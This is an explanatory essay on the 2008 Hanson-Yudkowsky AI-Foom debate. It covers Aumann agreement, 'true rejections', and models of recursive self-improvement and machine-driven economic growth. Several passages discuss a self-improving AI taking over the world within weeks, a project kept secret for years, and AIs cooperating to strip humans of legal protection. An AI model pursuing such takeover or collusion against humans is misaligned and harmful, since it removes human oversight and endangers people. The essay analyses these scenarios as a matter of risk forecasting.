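# "True Sources of Disagreement": Yudkowsky's 2008 attempt to explain why he and Robin Hanson disagreed about AI

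## The debate, and why both men thought it should end in agreement

"True Sources of Disagreement" is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 8 December 2008, near the end of a long public argument with the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world before anyone else caught up. After about a month of posts, neither had changed the other's mind much, and Yudkowsky tried to work out why. He guessed that Hanson filled his models with human-like agents and never examined their inner workings.

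Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had also trained in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky, who has no PhD, was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked on "Friendly AI", the problem of building a very capable AI whose values stay good for people. They wrote together on a blog, Overcoming Bias, about how human reasoning goes wrong and what people might do about it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprinted their debate posts, along with guest contributions by Carl Shulman and James Miller and some of the comments on the posts.

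### Foom, and who does the growing

"Foom", or hard takeoff, means a very fast rise in an AI's abilities driven by recursive self-improvement, a loop in which a system's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed (dx/dt = c), the distance covered grows linearly with time. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered (dx/dt = kx), the distance grows exponentially. He thought people had improved their science and tools for centuries without changing the brain that did the work, whereas an AI that rewrote its own design would improve the thing making the improvements. He expected the resulting curve to be flat below some threshold and to foom above it.

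Hanson thought historical trends gave some reason to watch for a transition, sometime in the next century and lasting several years, to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he doubted that the takeoff would be *local*, with one project or system pulling far ahead of everybody else. He also thought the first machine minds would probably be emulations (also called ems or uploads), which are copies of particular human brains running as software. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly before anyone emulated a brain.

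In "Wrapping Up", posted on 7 December, Hanson distinguishes a mind's *architecture*, its most important and least modular design features, from its *content*, the many small modular pieces it accumulates. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers keep to common standards so that systems can share it, the whole industry may grow very fast without any single project getting far ahead. A lone project has a much better chance of getting far ahead if most of the improvement comes from a few discoveries about architecture.

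### From UberTool to a pair of probabilities

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which plans to use its tools to improve one another in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers to build rapidly improving tools in 1962 and showed an audience of professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart predicted much of the future correctly, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

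In "Setting the Stage", on 18 November, he set out where things stood. The list of agreements is long, and a reader who knows only the quarrel may find it surprising. By Hanson's account both men thought that:

- machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserved attention already;
- it would more likely than not arrive within a century;
- hand-coding and brain emulation were both feasible routes to it;
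- long-term historical trends were suggestive, though only weakly;
- some people should be working on how to make such machines "friendly".

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over which route would succeed first. They differed much more over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. Hanson put that chance below 1% and estimated that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In odds, that is less than 1:99 against more than 1:9, so closing the gap would take evidence at least eleven times more likely on one view than on the other. Two people could differ by that much and still both think such a jump unlikely.

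Hanson wrote that they disagreed because they relied on different abstractions and gave different weight to their own personal analysis. He usually applied standard methods to odd topics. He relied on the economics of growth, and he accepted the view of most older AI researchers that success by direct coding was many decades off. Yudkowsky used concepts he had worked out for himself, which no wider community had yet adopted or tested, and Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show why they deserved trust. Yudkowsky answered that he had not invented the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed long before. Hanson replied that earlier descriptions had been hand-wavy by the standards of growth economics.

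They spent the next two days arguing about abstractions. Hanson said that to work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length and the mass of its head, but to decide whether to hold it up in a lightning storm, you need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. He argued that features are useful for particular purposes rather than "deep" in general. He thought the useful features for judging how machine minds would arrive were those that growth economists track, and that by those features the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar events. Yudkowsky asked where that grouping came from. He objected that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading nearly decides the argument in advance. He compared self-improving AI instead to the first molecule that copied itself, which no earlier trend would have predicted.

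Hanson then tried to state Yudkowsky's case in a post called "AI Go Foom". The book dates it 10 November, which cannot be right, since Hanson quotes his post of the 18th in it. Yudkowsky gave a hurried correction and added that he and Hanson were looking at the problem from such different angles that each found the other's wrongness more obvious than the other's rationality.

### Why a lasting disagreement looked like a mistake

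Hanson and Yudkowsky took their disagreement more seriously than most people would because they had a theorem in mind. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. A prior is what a person would believe before seeing any of the evidence. The result holds even if the two people have since seen quite different evidence.

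The demanding condition is "common knowledge", which requires that each person know the other's number, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Aumann gave a small example to show why anything less is not enough. There are four equally likely cases, and an event happens in cases 1 and 4. Ann (the names are added here) learns only whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob learns only whether it is case 4. In case 1, Ann gives the event a probability of 1/2. She would give the same number in any other case, so Bob knows it. Bob can rule out only case 4, so he gives the event a probability of 1/3, and Ann can work that out. Each knows the other's number, and they still differ. But their numbers are not common knowledge, because Bob cannot rule out case 3, in which Ann would not know whether his number was 1/3 or 1.

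If Ann and Bob announce their probabilities, they end up agreeing. When Bob announces 1/3, Ann and everyone else learn that case 4 is ruled out. If Ann had seen the pair 3–4, she would now drop to zero. She repeats 1/2, so Bob infers that she saw the pair 1–2 and moves to 1/2 himself.

Hanson had written about this with Tyler Cowen, a fellow economist at George Mason, in a 2004 paper whose acknowledgements list Yudkowsky among those who commented. *Are Disagreements Honest?* explains the proof through two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away and guess its age. In every situation where it is common knowledge that John's estimate is X and Mary's is Y, John's estimate is X, whatever his private reasons. So someone who shared his prior and knew only that they were in one of these situations should also estimate X. By the same reasoning, someone who shared Mary's prior and knew only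 this should estimate Y. If John and Mary have a common prior, the same information must lead to the same estimate, so X equals Y.

They also considered how much of this holds when people are less than ideal. If John and Mary are each slightly unsure that the other is honest or heard correctly, only a proportionately small disagreement may remain. They can also have many biases, as long as some clear-headed part of each can correct for them. But the result fails if their priors differ, and theorists disagree over whether rational people may have different priors. Cowen and Hanson sidestepped that dispute by asking whether people live up to the standards they apply to others. They mainly suspected that people have a built-in belief that they reason better than others. They cited a survey in which 94% of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague.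 People readily condemn such self-flattery in someone else, so Cowen and Hanson tentatively concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest, usually through self-deception.

They also argued that if John and Mary are rational truth-seekers, Mary should be unable to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below her latest one, because he has already absorbed the information in hers. The foom debate failed this test early, since any regular reader in November 2008 could have predicted that Hanson's next estimate would be lower than Yudkowsky's.

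Yudkowsky accepted the principle, and on 20 November he described himself and Hanson as two people "both of whom know that disagreement is not allowed" who persistently disagreed anyway. The theorem did not strictly apply to them, because neither was an ideal reasoner and nobody had shown that they shared a prior. Aumann himself had noticed that people who respect each other still disagree heartily, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. Yudkowsky and Hanson took from the theorem a working rule that each man's opinion is evidence, and that if it fails to move the other, one of them is probably weighing something wrongly.

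### The coin

Yudkowsky worked through how this can happen in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", which he posted on 10 December, two days after "True Sources of Disagreement". A fair coin has landed, and two people have independent evidence about the result. You report an 80% chance of heads, which is odds of 4:1. The other person hears this and replies: 25%, or 1:3. Evidence combines by multiplying odds. If they took your report at full strength, their own evidence must have been 1:12, and you should adopt their answer:

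4:1 × 1:12 = 4:12 = 1:3, or 25% heads

But perhaps they trust you less than you trust yourself. Say your arguments felt like 40:1 to you, and you had already cut that to 4:1 to allow for your own irrationality. They think you should have cut it to 2:1. Then their own evidence was only 1:6, since 2:1 × 1:6 also gives 1:3. If you still stand by your 4:1, you should reach a different figure:

4:1 × 1:6 = 4:6, or 40% heads

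The published post has 57% at this point, which does not follow from its own numbers. (57% corresponds to odds of 4:3. You would get that by multiplying your 4:1 by the other person's finished answer of 1:3, which already has some of your evidence in it.)

With the corrected figure, you are at 40% and they are at 25%, and the whole remaining gap comes from disagreement about how far your judgement deserves trust. This is hard to settle because you can see more of your own reasoning than they can, but you also have more reason to overrate it. Yudkowsky expected real arguments that got this far to trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise".

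Yudkowsky allowed that a person might still defend a lasting disagreement by saying that the other side's arguments are clearly flawed, that the other side has clearly not taken in the person's own arguments, or that the other side is clearly overconfident. He added that creationists use all three defenses against scientists. Hanson commented that if you knew your opponent kept disagreeing only when you clearly had one of those faults, you could infer from their persistence that you had one, and you should back down. To keep disagreeing on these grounds, you must also assume that your opponent doesn't believe that you follow the same rule.

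### True rejections

If a stubborn disagreement means that something has gone wrong, the reasons people give may be a poor guide to what it is. Yudkowsky took up this problem on 6 December in "Is That Your True Rejection?". He wrote that people who heard his stranger ideas often asked why they should believe someone without a PhD. He doubted that the missing degree had decided anything, since nobody raised it when he wrote about human rationality. He thought the listener had matched the idea to "science fiction" or "end-of-the-world cult" at the speed of perception, and had looked for a justification only when somebody later asked why. By a *true* reason he meant whatever actually caused the rejection at the time, whether or not it was a good argument.

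Yudkowsky's test of whether a stated objection was the real one was to meet it and see whether anything changed. Critics of Eric Drexler's ideas about molecular nanotechnology had told him to supply technical details, or to come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years doing both, and as far as Yudkowsky had heard, the critics had not changed their minds. Yudkowsky's own institute had taken on a professor as director of research, which had no effect either. He was an interested party recalling these cases from memory, and nobody had surveyed the critics. Still, he drew sound enough advice from them, which was to ask whether a complaint is what drove an investor or customer away before spending years fixing it.

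Applied to arguments between careful people, the idea gave him a prediction. Reasons that are easy to state would have come out in the first exchange, so whatever keeps a disagreement going must be hard to communicate or hard to expose. His candidates for the hard-to-communicate sort were:

- uncommon but well-supported science or mathematics;
- long chains of background steps that the other person lacks;
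- intuitions that resist being put into words;
- the outlook of a profession, which may have good grounds for it;
- patterns that one recognises from experience;
- plain habits of thought.

Yudkowsky then listed the embarrassing sources of disagreement: an emotional stake in one conclusion, fear of having a past mistake exposed, and deep self-deception for the sake of pride or some other benefit. He thought each party should look for the source of the disagreement in themselves first. In public, they could ask an opponent whether a simple-sounding reason was the true one or whether the disagreement came from some intuition or professional outlook. But they should leave the embarrassing possibilities to the opponent's own conscience, because in his experience public psychoanalysis ruins a conversation very fast.

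Hanson was not persuaded that there had to be a single true objection. He replied that many factors can contribute to an estimate, and that these can properly include whether a speaker has a PhD and what people with PhDs say after reviewing the claims. This makes Yudkowsky's test harder to interpret. If ten considerations together keep someone's estimate just under 1%, answering one of them may raise it to 2%. The objection was sincere and answering it helped, but the person still thinks you are wrong, so an observer would see no change.

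## What Yudkowsky named as the source, and how Hanson replied

Yudkowsky began "True Sources of Disagreement" by following his own advice to look for the source of the disagreement in himself first, since it is very hard to see inside someone else's head. On a walk the day before, he had asked himself, "What do you think you know, and why do you think you know it?" about his view of how much of AI reduces to large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. He wanted either to find out why he believed his answer or to doubt it enough to start again, and the effort exhausted him.

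Yudkowsky did not tell readers what he found. Two days later Hanson quoted the question and took later passages of the post, about the defects of the human brain, as Yudkowsky's answer. Yudkowsky replied that those passages had nothing to do with the question, which was just what he had been thinking about that day. On 11 December, in a post called "What I Think, If Not Why", he listed his beliefs, among them that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights, but he put off justifying them.

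Most of "True Sources of Disagreement" is about Hanson's half of the problem, and Yudkowsky offered his account of it as a guess.

### Opening the black box

Economic models contain agents, simplified people or firms that work, trade and invest. Yudkowsky complained that the agents in Hanson's future were "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only more numerous and cheaper to build, teach and run. He thought Hanson used the same model for ems and for hand-coded AIs. In that model, computing power would keep getting cheaper at its usual rate, labour would get cheaper with it, and the economy would double every month instead of every sixteen years, but the world would otherwise look much like ours.

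Yudkowsky wanted to know what happens when somebody opens the box and makes the mind inside faster, larger or differently designed. He admitted to a matching habit of seldom thinking about more than one box at a time. If he imagined having more hardware, he asked how to build a bigger brain with it. That habit leaves out the large community of people, each adding small improvements, that Hanson had stressed since his posts on Engelbart.

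Hanson replied in the comments that he had guessed the economy would double every week to every month, where Yudkowsky had evidently written six months. Yudkowsky had found different guesses in different places and agreed to change the text, so the version that he and Hanson reprinted has the shorter time. Hanson also pointed out that he had written explicitly about integrated communities of faster ems. This second correction weakens Yudkowsky's argument more, because the post still includes the complaint that Hanson's agents "aren't even any faster, let alone smarter". Yudkowsky was wrong about speed, so only his points about size and design remained.

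Hanson gave his main reply the next day, in a post called *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* He found the complaint odd, because people usually accuse economists of putting too little humanity into their models. By default, economists assume that people are identical, live forever, know everything, make no mistakes and want only material things for themselves, much as physicists assume frictionless surfaces. Every usable model leaves out nearly everything, so Hanson thought we should ask which omissions would mislead us most. To a first approximation, he wrote, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs.

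He then suggested ways to make the agents more like AIs. They could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds, as ems could. They might also buy and sell parts of minds, or let others inspect their minds to prove they were honest or would keep a promise.

Yudkowsky answered that this still left out the main thing, which was that AIs could expand their own brains and redesign their own software. He expected these changes to raise ability much more steeply than extra speed would, let alone extra numbers. Apart from that, he agreed that AIs would resemble economic agents more than humans do. Hanson replied that economists have many detailed models of how products improve, and that the mind parts agents could buy and sell already included better hardware and software. He called the questions of how easy such parts are to improve, and how much a better part adds to a mind's productivity,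 "exactly the debate we've been having".

I think Hanson was right that an economist can represent a redesigned mind. But a model that includes improvement can still give the wrong forecast if the modeller assumes that improvement is slow.

### Why a faster mind differs from more minds

Yudkowsky expected this mistake because he thought numbers, time, brain size and design each affect what minds can do in different ways. Ten thousand researchers working for one year can't do the same work as a hundred researchers working for a hundred years, even though the total researcher-years are equal, because much of science depends on earlier results. Unlike hiring more researchers, speeding up a hundred of them a hundredfold would leave time for results to build on each other. A chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do the thinking of one person. Chimpanzees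 also share 95% of our DNA but don't understand 95% of what we understand.

The chimpanzee comparison mixes size with design, since a human brain is more than an enlarged chimpanzee brain. Yudkowsky argued from size in a post of 9 December, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He asked readers to imagine an AI suddenly getting a thousand times as much computing power, and noted that humans have only four times the brain volume of chimps. A reader objected that bottlenose dolphins have about as much brain as humans and twice as much as other dolphins, but aren't massively more powerful than other dolphins. The objection weakens the argument from size alone, though it fits Yudkowsky's point that size and design scale differently.

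### What the physical figures establish

Yudkowsky next argued that the brain is far from the physical limits. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each synaptic operation gives off about a million times the theoretical minimum heat for a one-bit operation at room temperature. He concluded that physics should allow a brain of the same size and temperature to run a million times faster. Such a brain would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week.

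He used similar figures to answer Hanson, who had put "within a few weeks" in italics when describing how fast Yudkowsky thought an AI might take over the world. A week sounds short to a human, but a 2 GHz processor core performs two billion steps a second:

7 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 604,800 seconds

604,800 × 2,000,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ steps, one after another

At 200 steps a second, Yudkowsky's figure for humans, the same number of steps would take about 190,000 years.

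These calculations show that physics doesn't limit serious thought to human timescales, but they don't show how much thinking fits into a week. A brain has something like a hundred trillion elements working at once, so one step of a processor core does far less than one step of a brain. The calculations also don't show how many steps a discovery takes, or how often the thinker has to wait for an experiment. If half of a project's time is spent thinking and half waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster only about doubles its pace.

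### A week or a century

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky tried to derive a forecast from the sums. He described an Australian who put his chance of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. The man had treated the two outcomes as equally likely, even though only one combination of balls would win and millions would lose. "You won't win" sounds like a bold prediction to him, but it needs hardly any evidence. Yudkowsky called such a statement an *antiprediction*.

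At 2 GHz, a week is roughly 10¹⁵ steps and a century is roughly 10¹⁹. Yudkowsky thought this range was a narrow target on a scale of powers of ten, so an AI that foomed at all would probably need less than a week or more than a century. If it needed more than a century, a faster one would overtake it. He called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story".

It is naive mainly because the answer depends on where the scale starts. Yudkowsky mentioned a scale from the Planck time, an extremely short unit used in physics, to the age of the universe. That is about 61 powers of ten, and the range from a week to a century takes up only 6% of it. But more than half of the scale covers times too short for a single processor step. If you start at 10¹³ steps instead, or a little over an hour, the same range takes up nearly 30%. We know that every combination in a lottery is equally likely because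 of how the lottery is designed, but nobody has comparable grounds for spreading the odds evenly over powers of ten here.

One reader objected that progress up to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, even if later progress did not. This is a good objection, because human researchers would do the early work and set its pace. The reader also complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that foom was possible as if that made it inevitable. In the same exchange, Hanson clarified that his estimate of under 1% covered only an AI that was also unfriendly, such as one that killed or enslaved everyone. He added that even a 1% risk is serious.

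By 11 December Yudkowsky had said that his core argument did not depend on foom happening within a week. It would also hold if foom took two years, or about 10¹⁷ steps, although that falls in the middle of the range he had called a narrow target. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of.

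### The picture he could not believe

Yudkowsky expected the source of a lasting disagreement to be the point where one person tries to take the other's view seriously and runs into something that seems plainly impossible. He reached that point when he tried to picture a world of human-like black boxes that were merely cheaper to make.

Yudkowsky thought the world had broken with its past twice before, with human intelligence and, long before that, with the self-copying molecule he had brought up in November. That first replicator had to arise by accident, while the next could arise only because copies of the first already existed. He thought humans resembled the first replicator because evolution had produced their minds without any other mind designing them. He expected minds designed by other minds to come next, and these might have far larger brains, greater changes in design than those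 separating us from chimpanzees, and thinking speeds thousands or millions of times ours. He could not bring himself to believe that such changes would leave the world's basic pattern intact.

Yudkowsky honestly reported where his belief would not shift, as his procedure required, but his report is weaker as evidence. In "What Core Argument?", on 10 December, Hanson asked why anyone should accept the origins of life and of human minds as the right cases for comparison. Two cases picked for their large effects also can't show how often a new kind of thing arrives and changes much less.

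### Visible flaws and a heavy bumper

In the same post, Hanson said people had asked him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, but there was "just not much there". He estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. (Sixty doublings is actually about eighteen orders of magnitude.) Sixty doublings in a week is one every 2.8 hours. Hanson wrote that such growth was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate.

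Yudkowsky said that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right to him either, except perhaps at the very end. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the AI had nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson replied that he was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic output. There are roughly 10 billion humans, so an AI able to take over the world would need about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person, and it would presumably start with far less than one person's. Some of the gap between their numbers may come from measuring different things, since an AI could gain a very large amount of economic power from a much smaller improvement in its thinking.

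Yudkowsky argued in "True Sources of Disagreement" that evolution put the brain together haphazardly, and that people get even simple problems wrong. He added that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, we would be having this conversation at that lower level of intelligence. On this argument, humans are probably near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, so there should be plenty of room for greater intelligence.

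Hanson agreed that if evolution is stupid, there are probably substantial improvements in architecture to be found. But he argued that this didn't show how much architecture matters compared with content, or how easy it would be to find many powerful improvements quickly. He compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

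In the comments, Yudkowsky said he thought mind design would eventually reach diminishing returns, but not before the human level. He said an AI could start to move beyond that level by correcting visible flaws. In his view, scientists spend most of their effort on red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom, and cutting this waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

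The bumper comparison is fair to the argument as Yudkowsky gave it, because knowing that people chase red herrings does not tell you how to build a mind that recognises them in advance. But the comparison concerns what a human can do by looking at a flaw from outside, while Yudkowsky was mostly interested in what an AI could do once it could work on its own design. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had evidence about how quickly such an AI would find improvements.

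### War, law and common sense

Yudkowsky listed other likely sources of disagreement, and suspected that one of them, Hanson's picture of where Friendly AI would lead, supplied "emotional fuel". Hanson had described work on Friendly AI as "total war" and its result as "a God to rule us all", so he was presumably picturing a very different outcome from Yudkowsky's. Two days earlier Yudkowsky had advised against psychoanalysing an opponent in public, but he at least applied the suspicion to himself as well, allowing that others might think him emotionally unwilling to accept Hanson's future.

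On 11 December he explained why he thought the descriptions unfair. He said the programmers of a Friendly AI would have it work out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection, and act on whatever had the most coherent support, rather than give it their own values. He hoped that such an AI would set up better rules for the world and then fade into the background. Hanson answered that this was still Yudkowsky's choice of what the AI should love, and that many people would see an attempt to build an AI to take over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who volunteers to divide a pie fairly, and said such a person is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs all of it. He was answering the charge of selfishness, but other people could still feel threatened.

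They also disagreed about whether the law would protect humans in an economy run mostly by AIs. Hanson thought it would, because AIs would need legal institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk. Yudkowsky thought AIs could easily agree to exclude slow, defenceless and unproductive humans from the law's protection, so humans would be in danger even if no single AI pulled ahead of the others.

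Part of this argument was a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky had said that an economy of truly selfish humans would collapse or spend vastly more on policing, and Hanson thought this was why Yudkowsky feared selfish AIs. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* Hanson replied that economists understand well how selfish creatures cooperate. Yudkowsky then explained that his worry was the reverse, that AIs would cooperate very well and could do so against us. Humans have too little attention to watch everyone who might cheat them, whereas AIs could monitor all their investments at once and read their advisers' source code. Hanson's suggestion that AIs might open their minds to prove their commitments makes cooperation against us easier to imagine, since AIs could promise to exclude only humans. But they could also use this openness to commit to protecting everyone's rights, and neither man showed which they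 would choose.

The last item on Yudkowsky's list was Cyc, a project to build a large store of common-sense facts by hand. Yudkowsky took Hanson's admiration for it as a sign that they had extremely different pictures of how intelligence works. He thought intelligence was about being able to learn many things, and that AI researchers had collected facts because people find it easier to recite sentences than to describe how they learn. Hanson had said a few days earlier that by the information a mind needs, he meant anything that helps it focus its attention well, more than facts like "Paris is capital of France". He expected any successful AI to inherit large amounts of this information from humans, while Yudkowsky expected a well-designed one to learn what it needed from a few programmers and, later, from a huge pool of electronic data.

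## Was the stated objection the real one? The dispute over two growth models

Hanson had complained since November that Yudkowsky relied on *unvetted* abstractions, concepts of his own that no research community had tested. In "True Sources of Disagreement" Yudkowsky asked "in all humility" whether this was Hanson's true rejection. To check, he applied the objection to one of Hanson's growth models and compared that model with one he himself had published three days earlier.

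### Test near, apply far

Hanson had set out his rule on 3 December, in "Test Near, Apply Far". Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast distant topics. He said they could, but that doubts about the markets should be tested on nearer topics, where many similar forecasts come due within a short time and can be compared with those of rival methods. Similarly, he argued, someone who explains the huge voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter should ask where nearby we could find or make some. New theories are very easy to invent, so Hanson wanted each one to prove useful where we know a lot before anyone relied on it where we know little.

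Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before it happened. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had, and that some observers might not have had enough to do a decent job. Requiring tested ideas guards against invented theories, but it can leave a forecaster with nothing good to say about an event unlike familiar ones. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether self-improving AI would be such an event.

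Yudkowsky replied more fully the next day in "Underconstrained Abstractions". He argued that a theory can fit the past without gaining much support from it, because other theories may fit equally well. Commenters had pointed him to economists' work on *endogenous growth*, which explains improvements in productivity inside the model instead of taking them as given. Some of the leading work treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. If you combine ideas three at a time, 100 old ideas give 161,700 combinations. Yudkowsky pointed out that the economists then used only one consequence of this, that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any theory with that feature would fit the same growth figures, so the figures can't show whether new ideas come from combining old ones.

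Hanson asked whether one unrealistic model made a whole field useless. He said he relied where possible on fields in which hundreds of researchers had worked full-time for decades, checking their abstractions against each other and against data. He added that he was asking only for vetting, a lower standard than verification.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky presented his model on 5 December in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). It begins with a friend who buys a $10,000 bond, spends the $500 it pays each year, and thinks he has discovered compound interest. His total earnings still rise in a straight line, at $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. To get exponential growth, he must keep reinvesting what his investments pay.

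Yudkowsky thought the chip maker Intel was like this friend. Its engineers use computers to design better computers, but he guessed that giving them ten-year-old machines would slow them only slightly, so that chips might double in power every nineteen months instead of eighteen. He said he was ready for someone at Intel to correct him. Hanson later noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree.

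Then Yudkowsky supposed that the engineers themselves were uploads running on the chips they made. Moore's Law is the observed tendency of computing power to double every year and a half or two. If we choose convenient units, computer speed after time t is e^t. Yudkowsky proposed that what really matters is the time that researchers experience, which he called y. Human researchers always think at the same speed, so y and t have been the same thing and the historical record can't tell us which one matters. For uploads they come apart, because faster chips pack more thinking into each calendar month:

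dy/dt = computer speed = e^y

To solve this, divide by e^y and integrate:

e^(−y) dy = dt

−e^(−y) = t − C

y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. With an 18-month doubling time you can see why by taking one doubling at a time. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then move to chips that are twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work takes 9 calendar months, the one after takes 4.5, and so on:

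18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... = 36 months

If the researchers upgrade continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, they get there sooner, after 18/ln 2 months (about 26). They reach 64 times their original speed about 12 days before that.

### How much depends on the research curve

This result depends heavily on the assumption that speed grows exponentially with research time. Suppose that it grows as a power of research time instead, so that dy/dt = y^a, and start from y = 1:

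- if a = 1/2, then y = (1 + t/2)², which keeps growing but never runs away;
- if a = 1, then y = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth;
- if a = 2, then y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

y becomes infinite in a finite time only if a is greater than 1. This happens at t = 1/(a − 1), so it takes ten times as long when a is 1.1 as when a is 2.

Yudkowsky told Hanson in the comments that this kind of recursion doesn't have to produce a sudden rise. He added that if research has sublinear returns, the recursive version will be slower than the original, but his own equation doesn't support that. If the original is y = √t, the recursive version grows roughly as t²/4, which soon overtakes it, so the recursion still speeds up growth, though not without limit.

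We can't tell from the history of chips which curve is right. In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky mentioned that the same record might reflect investment in factories and research that grew even faster than computing power. If investment had doubled every year while chip speed doubled every 18 months, speed would have grown as total investment to the power 2/3. In that case, the speed of a fixed group of researchers running on their own chips would never run away. Yudkowsky's complaint about the economists, that the past fits several theories equally well, therefore also applies to the central assumption of his own model.

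He acknowledged the model's other limits. He said it was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and that real physics doesn't allow infinite computation in a finite time. A stall in chip progress that would last ten years in a human world would also last ten years of the uploads' own time, which is about eight weeks of ordinary time at 64 times human speed. He assumed that the uploads' robots and sensors sped up along with them, and said that if these were the bottleneck, one should use the research curve for sensors and robots instead. He also thought the model left out the interesting part of an intelligence explosion, because its researchers become faster but no smarter.

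### Hanson's equations

Hanson had announced the first version of his own model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The paper that Yudkowsky asked readers to compare with his "Moore's Researchers" is Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which starts from a textbook equation for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Hanson made them add up to less than 1, so that doubling all the inputs produces less than twice the output.

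His main addition was to write labour as L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace humans. At first such machines cost too much, so nobody builds any, and human wages rise with output per person, as they have so far. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until these earn the same return as ordinary computers. Human wages must then fall about as fast as computer prices, though people could still grow rich if they owned a fixed share of the capital.

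Hanson derived the economy's steady growth rate from these assumptions. He let the human population grow by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and he let computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, growth before machine workers arrive is:

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year

After they arrive, labour becomes one more thing that computers supply, so its 0.25 moves over to the computers' share:

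(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. When Hanson raises the exponents by a fifth and adjusts technology to keep present growth the same, the doubling time falls to less than six months. Yudkowsky probably took the six-month figure that Hanson corrected from this result. Hanson also tries versions in which machines take over jobs one type at a time, and in which software and education count separately from other capital, and growth still rises at least as much.

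### Was computer progress built in or explained?

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had treated Moore's Law as exogenous, meaning that computers in the model get cheaper at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Hanson replied that he had made Moore's Law endogenous by using "learning by doing", in which technology improves with practice.

Yudkowsky was right about the main models. Hanson described his model in his abstract as a "simple exogenous growth model", and the rise from 4.3% to 45% depends on computer prices that halve every two years no matter who is doing the research. But Hanson had also tried learning by doing, in a short section on variations. There, general technology improves as a power φ of all the output produced so far, and computers get cheaper as a power ψ of all the computers used so far. The steady growth rate becomes:

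human share × population growth / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

(One of Hanson's intermediate lines ties computer prices to the growth of output. The final equation and the numbers need the growth in the stock of computers instead.)

Hanson chose φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89 to match present growth. The denominator is then about 0.088, and the economy doubles every 16 years, as before. If machines take over a little human work, so that the human exponent falls from 0.25 to 0.241 and the computers' exponent rises to match, the doubling time drops to 13 months. If it falls to 0.24, the denominator becomes negative and no steady growth rate exists. Growth then keeps accelerating, as it does in Yudkowsky's model.

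Hanson set this version aside "to remain conservative". He also assumed diminishing returns to all inputs "to avoid super-exponential growth", though growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns. These were reasonable choices for a paper meant to show that even cautious assumptions lead to very fast growth, but they mean that he assumed the steadiness of growth in his main models. He defended the paper by pointing to learning by doing, which is the part of it that most resembles the view he was arguing against.

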